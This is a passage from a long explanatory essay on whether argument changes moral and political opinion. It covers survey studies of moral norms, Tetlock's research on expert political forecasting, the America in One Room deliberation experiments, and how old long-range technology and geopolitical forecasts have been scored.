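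Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 General Social Survey questions about attitudes and behaviour, which the same people answered repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. The answers fitted settled dispositions somewhat better than updating. Lasting change was more common among younger people and on high-profile issues such as gay rights. A later test with a different statistical model and more than 500 questions found even stronger evidence of settled dispositions.

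These panels followed people for only a few years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from much longer panels that attitudes do shift after major life transitions. But these shifts may owe more to people's new circumstances than to any argument.

### A model of persuasion

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed a theory in 2015 that gives arguments the main role in changing moral opinion, and in 2019 they tested it with Irina Vartanova and Fredrik Jansson on 44 years of American polls. The theory builds on psychological research that sorts moral arguments by the concerns they appeal to. Nearly everyone cares about harm, fairness and liberty, but conservatives care much more than liberals about loyalty, authority and purity. A position that people can defend on grounds of harm, fairness or liberty can therefore appeal to more people.

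In 2000, 62% of Americans opposed legal recognition of same-sex marriage, and by 2015, 60% supported it. Over the same years, the share who found abortion morally acceptable stayed at around 45%. *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country* (Souza, 2020) reports that supporters of same-sex marriage appeal to fairness, while opponents appeal mostly to purity and authority. On abortion, both sides invoke harm and fairness, so neither has much of an advantage.

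In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) turn this idea into a forecast by measuring how well each kind of argument fits each position. Participants answer yes or no to a moral question, such as whether they favour the death penalty. From a list of generic arguments ("someone acts unfairly"), they tick those that justify their own answer and then those that people on the other side would use. For each argument about harm, fairness or liberty, the researchers subtract the share who chose it for one position from the share who chose it for the other. If 70% ticked a fairness argument for allowing something and 20% ticked it for forbidding it, the difference would be 0.5. The average of these differences is the "argument advantage", which lies between −1 and 1.

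People on opposite sides of an issue give almost the same scores. If they didn't, the measure might only reflect which position was already popular.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, write out the model of persuasion in equations. Let *q* be the share of liberals in a population, and let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the position with the advantage. Its share overall is then *m* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c*. In each period a person has a small probability *d* of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. If that opinion differs from her own, she adopts it with probability *s*, with one exception. Liberals abandon the advantaged position with a probability of only (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. The changes per period are

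change in *l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*m* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *m*)]

change in *c* = *ds*[(1 − *c*)*m* − *c*(1 − *m*)] = *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

In each bracket, the first term counts people who join the position and the second counts those who leave it. Suppose that at the start half of each group holds the position, with *ds* = 0.1, *a* = 0.4 and equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. In the first period the position gains one percentage point among liberals and nothing among conservatives. From the second period on, conservatives follow slowly, because they now meet slightly more people who hold it. If nothing else intervenes, both groups end up close to unanimous, so free argument eventually produces consensus in this model.

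The process depends on people discussing the issue, as Strimling told Nautilus. It is also slow where both sides have strong arguments. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, he gave this as the reason for the slower change in opinion on euthanasia.

### How well the forecasts did

Strimling and colleagues first tested the method on the past, using survey data up to 2010 to predict 63 American opinions in 2018. The root-mean-square error was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending each opinion's past trend and 6.7 for assuming no change. But the argument scores date from around the end of the period. Participants may have known by then which arguments had won, and that could have influenced what they ticked.

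The second test avoids this problem, because the three researchers published their forecasts before the next survey results came out. For the 60 opinions in the 2021 survey, the forecasts had a typical error of 5.4 points. Extending past trends gave the same error, and assuming no change gave 5.7. The forecasts got the direction of change right for 68% of the opinions and explained 13% of the variation in how much opinions moved. This was a success by the criterion the researchers had registered in advance, but a small one, since the typical error was only about 0.3 points lower than assuming no change.

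Unusual circumstances may partly explain why the forecasts did not do better. The pandemic forced the survey to switch from interviews to web questionnaires, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol probably also shifted some opinions directly. When Strimling and colleagues left out 14 questions related to those events, the forecasts got the direction right for 76% of the rest and did better than past trends, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

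The 2025 study covered 33 issues in 94 societies. An issue's argument advantage had a correlation of 0.63 with how its norms changed worldwide, so it accounts for about 40% of the variation in that change across issues. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and grew fastest. The clearest exception was equal rights for legal immigrants, which lost support despite having one of the largest advantages. In her dissertation on Brazil, Souza also found that the advantage predicted the direction and speed of change.

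### Whether the arguments were the cause

Even a perfect correlation would leave open whether arguments caused the change. If growing prosperity made people care less about authority and purity, positions that rest on those concerns would lose support even if nobody persuaded anybody. Strimling and colleagues consider a theory of this kind by Inglehart and object that it hasn't explained why some norms change faster than others. But it could easily explain this, since positions that depend more on authority and purity should lose support faster.

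Personal contact is another possible cause of the change. In a survey by NORC for the Los Angeles Times, most American adults said they knew someone gay or lesbian, compared with a quarter in 1985. The Prindle Institute suggests that contact and argument work together, because people take an argument seriously only when it comes from someone they trust and respect. This is plausible, and it makes it very hard to tell how much of the change came from argument. Acceptance also makes it easier for gay people to be open about their lives, so some of the contact may be an effect of the change in opinion.

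Two studies bear more directly on persuasion. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. The results supported the assumption that arguments based on harm and fairness persuade more widely than those based on authority and purity. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who often discuss politics hold more liberal moral opinions than other liberals, while conservatives' opinions differ little with how often they discuss it. The model predicts this pattern, but people with firmer liberal views may simply enjoy talking about politics more.

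Some evidence also suggests that people pick arguments to suit views they already hold. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* reports that Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues found this in debates about women's bodily autonomy, where people often appealed to harm strategically. This doesn't refute the theory, because an insincere argument can still persuade a listener, but it does mean that the reasons people give in public are poor evidence of what persuaded them.

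### Values moving apart

Data from the World Values Survey suggest that countries have not grown more alike in their values, although one might expect them to if the same arguments favour the same positions everywhere. The survey has questioned representative samples of adults around the world since 1981. Forty questions about values appeared in all seven waves up to 2022, and 76 countries took part at least twice, with 406,185 respondents. For each question, the standard deviation of the countries' average answers in a wave measures how far apart the countries were.

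The spread grew over time on 27 of the 40 questions, including by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The main divide is between rich Western countries and the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, Australia's average rating of how justifiable divorce is rose from 0.45 to 0.74 between the first and last surveys, while Pakistan's rose from 0.10 to 0.15.

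Thirteen questions, however, showed no such divergence, and neighbouring countries have become more alike. Most of the divergence on the seven most divisive questions came in the first five waves, and the spread then levelled off. Among 33 countries with data from each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but not detectably further apart in the 2010s.

Countries that change in the same direction at different speeds also move apart for a time, so this divergence is less of a problem for the argument model than it seems. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both Canada (0.49 to 0.74) and Hong Kong (0.29 to 0.44) between about 2000 and 2020, but the gap between them grew by half. In the 2025 study, change was faster in societies with more liberal moral outlooks. However, Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. If the model is right, the gaps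 should eventually close, but so far they have at best stopped growing.

### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Surveys can't separate the effect of arguments from that of other social changes, but a classroom experiment comes closer. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant.

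Afterwards 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

The effect on purchases is impressive for so little teaching, and purchases are much better evidence than students' own reports of what they eat. But it isn't clear what caused the effect. In a follow-up published in 2021, all the students read an argument for vegetarianism and half also saw a film with factory-farm footage. The film made no detectable difference to their opinions, but the drop in meat purchases seemed to come mainly from those who had seen it. Only 113 students supplied receipts, so this is weak evidence at most.

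The students in both experiments saw arguments for only one side, so neither experiment tested whether argument leads people to agree. A class that read a good defence of meat-eating might have moved the other way.

### What reflection does to disagreement

Philosophers hope for more from argument than one-sided persuasion. Many of them describe a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. Where the two conflict, she revises whichever she finds less credible, and continues until they fit. The usual worry is that people who start from different judgements will end up with different but coherent views.

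Andreas Freivogel tested this with computer simulations in *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023). A simulated agent begins by accepting or rejecting some sentences from a small pool with fixed logical relations. It then chooses the theory with the best weighted score for accounting for its commitments and explaining much with few principles. Next it adjusts its commitments to fit the theory, with a penalty for departing from its initial commitments, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

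Agents with different starting points often reached different equilibria, but on the whole they agreed more at the end than at the beginning. Freivogel concludes that the method allows several justified views, but not just any view.

People in real disputes have a harder task than these agents because they also disagree about which inferences are valid and how much simplicity should count. Moral philosophers have practised something like this method for decades and remain split over the main ethical theories. The simulations also can't show that the agents moved toward the truth, because a shared preference for simple theories would make their views converge whether or not simple theories are correct.

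### Abolition and equal rights

Optimists about moral argument usually point to history. Slavery was legal and widely accepted for thousands of years, and today hardly anyone defends it. In 2016 the philosopher Michael Huemer argued that societies worldwide have moved toward liberal views on slavery, torture, war and the status of women, and that the best explanation is that people have been discovering moral truths. If he is right, moral views are converging slowly, and surveys that start in 1973 or 1981 miss most of the change.

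Sceptics attribute moral change to interests and institutions rather than arguments. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up the slave trade and then slavery because its sugar colonies were declining and its manufacturers wanted free trade. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantation economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In 1999 Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year for about sixty years. If they are even roughly right, economic interest can't explain British abolition by itself.

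The sceptics have a better point about timing, since the central arguments were available long before the reforms. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in 1688 by appeal to the golden rule, but the British Parliament voted to end it in most of the empire only in 1833, with £20 million in compensation for the slaveholders. Ending slavery in the United States took a civil war. Mary Wollstonecraft defended the rights of women in 1792, but many countries gave women the vote only during or just after the First World War. Something other than the arguments must explain why the reforms came when they did. The arguments may still have been necessary, since reformers learned from them what to do with an opportunity.

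Both readings also face a problem that no historical evidence can remove. People who judge the past by moral views they learned from their own society will find that opinion moved toward those views. Most people today would find it absurd to doubt that abolition was progress, but their agreement isn't independent evidence that it was, because they inherited the view from the side that won.

In "Convergence and Compromise" (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that people with far more time and resources would converge on the right moral view and act on it. They argue that much of today's moral agreement concerns goods that nearly everyone needs whatever else they value, and that this agreement could disappear once people can pursue more ambitious aims. People might also come to know the moral truths, if there are any, and still not care enough to follow them. If there are none,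 people who start from different values have no common answer to find.

They put more hope in compromise. People who want different things can often trade so that each gets most of what matters to them, though this could go badly if some use threats. Nobody has observed reflection under such conditions, so their case rests on argument alone, but Freivogel's simulations also produced partial agreement.

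## Political experts' predictions and citizens' deliberation

Political views often lead to predictions that later events can test, whereas no later event shows who was right about a moral question. Someone who thinks that sanctions bring down dictators, or that deficits cause inflation, can make a prediction that turns out to be wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts' predictions for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

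### How Tetlock kept score

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, they worked in politics, universities, business and journalism, and made predictions both inside and outside their own fields. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. WNYC Studios puts the total at more than 82,000 predictions and the Long Now Foundation at 28,000 forecasts. These can both be right, since the larger total may count each question's three probabilities separately.

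Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. She discriminates well if she gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

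The Brier score combines the two. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. With three possible outcomes, it is the sum of the three squared differences. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all her questions. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives 0.25.

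Suppose an expert gives ten events an 80% chance and ten others a 20% chance. Six of the first ten happen, and two of the second ten. Her forecasts are off by 0.8 for the four likely events that don't happen and the two unlikely ones that do. Those six squared errors are 0.64 each, or 3.84 together. Her other fourteen forecasts are off by 0.2, so their squared errors are 0.04 each, or 0.56 together. Her Brier score is the average squared error, 4.40/20, or 0.22.

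That score has three parts. Eight of the twenty events happened, so someone who knew only this overall rate and answered 40% every time would score 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The expert improves on this by 0.04 through discrimination, because the events in her two groups happened at different rates. She loses half of that improvement (0.02) to poor calibration, because she was overconfident about her "80%" events, only 60% of which happened.

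### Experts, simple rules and foxes

Tetlock found few signs that experts predicted better in their own fields than outside them, or better than a rule that gives every outcome the same chance. They did not clearly beat crude rules in any field, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue, and formal statistical models did better still. The experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates who had read only short briefings, so some knowledge helped, but knowledge beyond that of a well-read outsider seemed to add little.

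Philip Tetlock calls serious overconfidence his major finding in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. Whether an expert was on the left or the right made little difference, but style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and explain most events by it, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them a little. Foxes were better calibrated and discriminated better, though they still did worse than the statistical models. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range predictions in their own specialism, perhaps because they knew enough there to build an elaborate case for a favourite theory.

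The styles also sound different. Hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, while foxes often said "maybe". The experts journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate, which is a problem for anyone who judges experts by how they argue.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in 2007 that Tetlock had understated what experts know. Tetlock left out questions that experts would have found too easy, and those questions would have shown their expertise most clearly. Caplan also thought the natural comparison was with ordinary people, not random guessing. Both points are fair. The study shows that experts do badly on questions they find hard, which is a narrower result than many readers took from it.

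Later tournaments answer part of this objection. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, had teams of forecasters compete on questions that it wrote. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and assigned them at random to different conditions. About an hour of training in probability improved Brier scores by roughly a tenth, and people in teams did better than people who worked alone. Each year the project put its best 2% of forecasters into elite teams. These superforecasters mostly kept their lead in later years, which they would not have done if they had only been lucky.

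Everyone in the tournament faced the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain these differences. But most questions had answers within a year, and forecasters saw their scores while they could still learn from them. Someone who forecasts 20 years or more ahead doesn't get that feedback. A tournament also scores predictions, not the theories behind them, and a sound view of Russian politics can still produce a wrong forecast about one election.

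### A weekend in Dallas

Most disputes between voters are partly about values, so no forecast could settle them, but argument might still bring the two sides closer. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known test of this, America in One Room. It used deliberative polling, which surveys a random sample of the public before and after they have had time and information to discuss an issue.

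The research organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters from a nationally representative panel, and they spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at home. The participants received arguments for and against 47 policy proposals in briefing materials checked by experts with opposing views. They discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and put questions to panels of competing experts. Nobody had to reach a consensus or vote in front of others. At the start and end, each person privately rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

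The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, most Democrats who took a side disagreed with most Republicans who did, and at least 15% of each party had chosen the most extreme rating on their party's side. The table gives the average ratings for six of these proposals, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
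| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Continue DACA (protection for people brought to the US illegally as children) | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 5.7 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

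By the researchers' count, the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the change was significant compared with the control group. The average gap across all 26 fell by almost a quarter, from 3.9 points to 3.0. Democrats' warmth toward Republicans also rose, from 19 to 33 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Republicans' warmth toward Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly moved.

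On 19 of the 26 proposals the two parties' averages moved in the same direction, although in some cases one of them barely moved, so the parties were not mainly meeting in the middle. Republicans shifted more on immigration and Democrats more on expensive economic programmes. The gap usually narrowed because the party that started further from the position both were moving towards had more room to move.

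*Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, an essay by the team in Persuasion, claims significant depolarisation on all 26 proposals. In the 2021 paper, that is true only of people who began at 0 or 10, the ends of the scale, and so could move only inward. The result holds after comparison with the control group, which allows for this, but it is less surprising than the essay suggests.

People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics may also be unusually open to persuasion. Beforehand, however, the participants and the control group gave similar answers about whether people who strongly disagree with them have good reasons.

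### What lasted

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single liberal-to-conservative score. Ten months after Dallas, participants had moved much of the way back toward their original scores, and the remaining change appeared to vanish when compared with the control group.

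Shortly before the 2020 election, however, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points and the control group by only 3.8. The researchers think that the weekend made people more politically engaged, so that they followed the campaign and voted more in line with their policy views. This explains only part of the difference. They estimate that the weekend, by changing policy opinions, raised the chance of voting for Biden by about two percentage points, but a 24-point difference in the margin implies a difference of about twelve points in his share of the vote.

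Changes in opinion lasted better after a later online edition about election rules. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's follow-up report, *America in One Room*, Republican support for restoring voting rights to people released from prison rose from 35% to 57% during the event and was 48% three months later. Democratic support for random ballot audits rose from 43% before the event to 55% three months after it. However, the report comes from the organisers and includes a selection of significant findings, and its follow-up came after three months rather than ten.

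A smaller edition, held in Philadelphia in June 2025 with 175 Pennsylvania voters, showed that deliberation can also move people to the right. Fewer than half of the Democrats had supported requiring voters to show photo ID obtained with proof of citizenship, but 57% did after the discussions (Spotlight PA, 2025).

### How arguments can work while the gap remains

In Dallas, people in both parties often changed their views in the same direction. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that this is the normal response to political information. Across many randomised experiments, people who disagreed about a policy moved towards the argument they had read, and by similar amounts. The effects were small, typically about five percentage points, and only a third to a half remained after ten days.

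In one experiment, people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax and then rated the idea from 1 to 7. Among online participants, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among people who worked in or around policymaking, the effects were 0.52 and 0.29. Support rose in both parties, but the online shifts were only loosely parallel, since the Republican effect was twice as large and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

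Such persuasion need not bring agreement. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B support a policy, and every argument moves either group by five points, two of which remain after ten days. If both groups hear the same argument, they will still be 40 points apart.

| Situation | Group A | Group B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any argument | 70% | 30% | 40 | 50% |
| Both read an argument in favour | 75% | 35% | 40 | 55% |
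| The same people ten days later | 72% | 32% | 40 | 52% |
| Instead, each reads only its own side's argument | 75% | 25% | 50 | 50% |

In the second row, the argument has changed everyone's view, but the groups are as far apart as before. In the last row, the groups have moved further apart even though both respond to arguments in the same way. A widening gap is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped listening to reasons.

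Coppock and Andrew Guess also repeated the death-penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents each preferred the study that favoured their own side. The original experiment asked people how they thought their views had changed. Coppock and Guess instead assigned the evidence at random and measured views directly, and they found that both camps moved toward the evidence they saw. People still thought worse of studies that went against their side, so they can apparently rate an opponent's argument as weak and be moved by it anyway.

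Five political scientists discussed the limits of these findings in Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*. Diana Mutz asked how parallel movement could produce consensus. John Sides pointed out that Coppock sets aside messages about which party supports what, and that these may make up most of politics. These messages often push the two parties in opposite directions. Jamie Druckman added that the absence of backlash doesn't rule out biased reasoning, which might weaken the effect of unwelcome evidence without reversing it.

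### Well informed and further apart

In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff used data from the General Social Survey to test whether Americans who know more disagree less about science. Beliefs about stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution differed by both politics and religion, and beliefs about climate change differed by politics. On all four topics, the differences were larger among people with more education and greater scientific literacy, although they should have been smaller if disagreement came mostly from ignorance. There was little sign of this pattern on genetically modified food or nanotechnology.

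*Understanding factual belief polarization* reports that highly educated people are less likely to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, yet political ideology predicts their views about it most strongly. Drummond and Fischhoff compared different people at one time, so their data can't show that education makes people's views diverge. Educated people may know better which position their political side takes.

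One explanation is bias. Dan Kahan has argued that people use their reasoning skills to defend their group's views, so the most skilled defend them best. But few people seem to harden their views when they see new evidence. In the *Contested science* experiment, 11.9% of participants became more extreme in their existing view of climate change after seeing evidence, and 8.76% became more extreme in their view of nanotechnology.

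The other explanation is that people reason properly from different starting points. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after seeing new evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Coppock gives the example of a sceptic who thinks there is a 1% chance that climate change is real. She also thinks there is a 99% chance that scientists would report warming if climate change were real, and a 98% chance if it were not. If she follows the rule, a new report of warming will raise her belief only from 1% to 1.01%.

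Political scientists have argued about whether partisans behave like this. Alan Gerber and Donald Green thought that the parallel movement of Democrats' and Republicans' opinions fitted Bayes' rule. Larry Bartels replied that people who read the evidence in the same way should eventually agree, so parallel movement is a sign of bias. John Bullock then showed that such people may not come to agree if the thing they are judging keeps changing. Coppock concludes that Bayes' rule can accommodate any pattern of opinion change because it leaves people free to decide what the evidence means, which would let almost anyone's views be defended as the result of different priors.

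People lose this freedom if they have to say in advance what the evidence would mean to them, and Tetlock had asked some of his experts to do so. They stated how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how likely an event was if that view was correct, and how likely it was if a rival's view was correct. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her view, and thinks the event has a 90% chance if she is right and a 30% chance if her rival is. If the event doesn't happen, then by her own numbers her confidence should fall to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.14), or about 36%.

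Experts whose predictions failed typically lowered their confidence by much less than their own probability estimates implied they should, and hedgehogs fell further short than foxes. Many said that they had almost been right, or that events would still prove them right. Some of these excuses may have been true. But experts whose predictions came true seldom considered that they had almost been wrong, and this asymmetry is hard to explain by different priors.

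## Long-range forecasts and the tournament on extinction risk

Most of the political forecasts that Tetlock scored came due within five years. Other predictions from the last century looked several decades ahead, and many of these have now come due, so researchers can check them.

### Scoring old predictions

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to forecasting, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, cites a biographer of Kahn who called the book the most important work in futurology. In it, they listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the century ended. A panel of technologists and futurists later rated fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication (Albright 2002, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About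 the Future?*).

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found a similar result for predictions by Americans before the Second World War. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. By contrast, Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, assessed several authors' forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and called their accuracy "respectably high". Both men worked at the US Army's research laboratory and argue that such forecasts can guide research spending, so they had an interest in finding the forecasts accurate.

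In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky describes how he commissioned the research firm Arb to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories rather than for having been right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and, with help from contractors, scored the hundreds of predictions it found. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road.

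Scorers disagree widely about the accuracy of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts ever faster technological progress. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, credits him with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86%, citing a list on Wikipedia. On a strict reading, which counts a prediction only if it came true as written and on time, 4 of the 59 ratable predictions on that list were correct. Volunteers in two projects scored the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book and got results between these two. Karnofsky reports that true and false predictions were about equally common for 2009, but that false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one for 2019.

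*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored probabilities instead of plain predictions. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had asked forecasters how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. In the table, a forecast counts as right if it fell on the correct side of 50%.

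| Forecasts | Number | Scored by | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations | 100 | Panel of technologists and futurists | About 45% |
| Asimov, 30 years ahead or more | 52 | Arb and contractors | 44% |
| Clarke, 30 years ahead or more | 277 | Arb and contractors | 47% |
| Heinlein, 30 years ahead or more | 60 | Arb and contractors | 32% |
| Kurzweil, Wikipedia's list | 59 | Strict reading | 7% |
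| Nuclear status, specialists' forecasts | 42 questions | Tetlock and colleagues | 96% |
| Border changes, specialists' forecasts | 40 questions | Tetlock and colleagues | 90% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the difference between political scientists and novelists in this table comes from what the forecasters said and how others scored it, so the table doesn't show that political scientists forecast twice as well.

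Vague wording is the most common problem. Luke Muehlhauser's survey for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, points out that nobody can reliably score a forecast if its meaning is unclear. Even precise forecasts can be impossible to score, because the statistics needed to check them may no longer exist decades later. Most of the predictions Arb found had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed the average time span of the author's dated predictions. Arb also marked as clearly right a passage that no outcome could have proved wrong, which said that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest".

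Scorers also differ in how they treat near misses. Karnofsky's percentages leave out predictions that Arb classed as ambiguous or nearly right. If these count as wrong, Asimov's success rate falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. Neither method is obviously correct, because only the near misses in this group failed.

Forecasters can raise their success rate by choosing safe predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan, who criticised Tetlock's choice of questions, at one stage reported winning all 23 of his public bets. He mostly bets against people who expect something dramatic. This is useful, and he probably has good judgement about which bets to take, but someone who only bets this way will not be the first to foresee a major change. Arb tried to allow for easy predictions by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. On predictions rated 4 or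 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. The scorers had to guess what people found obvious at the time, which is hard once you know what happened.

The most serious problem is that a hit rate means little without a baseline. After 25 years, the answer was "yes" for only 5 of Tetlock's 42 nuclear questions, so someone who knew nothing about the countries could have been right on 88% of them by always answering "no". A futurist who is right about half the time may be far more impressive if her predictions seemed unlikely when she made them. Nobody knows what a sensible contemporary would have scored on Asimov's list, and Karnofsky acknowledges that he has no clear benchmark.

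### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues could do better because their forecasters gave probabilities for a fixed set of questions. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups included specialists in nuclear proliferation, and the 1997 group also included specialists in border disputes. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

The researchers compared their Brier scores (lower is better) with those of two simple rules. One rule gives every change a probability of zero. The other gives every country the rate at which changes happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

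| 25-year forecasts | Changes | "No change" rule | True-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat both rules, so they knew something about the next 25 years. On nuclear weapons, the specialists knew more than the non-specialists. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while the non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they put a country's chance above 50% at any of the three horizons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

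Specialists had no advantage on borders, and forecasts about borders also got worse faster as the horizon lengthened. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion paper, reports that, given one country that went nuclear within 25 years and one that didn't, specialists' forecasts had a 97% chance of ranking them correctly and generalists' forecasts had an 89% chance. The equivalent figure for the easiest border task, which had a horizon of only five years, was 86%.

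These are good results, but the study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a chance, and they call the period placid. Their scale had steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to round it to zero. The five nuclear "yes" answers involve only three countries, since Pakistan and North Korea each appear in both years and India once. A forecaster with one good insight about Pakistan got credit for it several times. The statistical tests treat forecasts about the same country at 5, 10 and 25 years as separate evidence, which makes the specialists' lead look more certain than it is.

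In 1997 the same forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists put it at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others put it at 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. But over 100 years the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40% and 42%.

One can check whether such numbers are consistent with each other. If the risk in each period is *f* and the periods are independent, the risk over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A risk of 11% per 25 years therefore gives about 37% over a century, close to the specialists' 40%. The non-specialists' 18% gives about 55%, well above their 42%. The check is rough, because it applies the formula to group averages and assumes a constant risk, but it suggests the specialists were more consistent.

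The specialists' better score also depends on there having been no nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Twenty-five years without a rare catastrophe are weak evidence that the people who thought it unlikely were right rather than lucky.

### Is the record good or bad?

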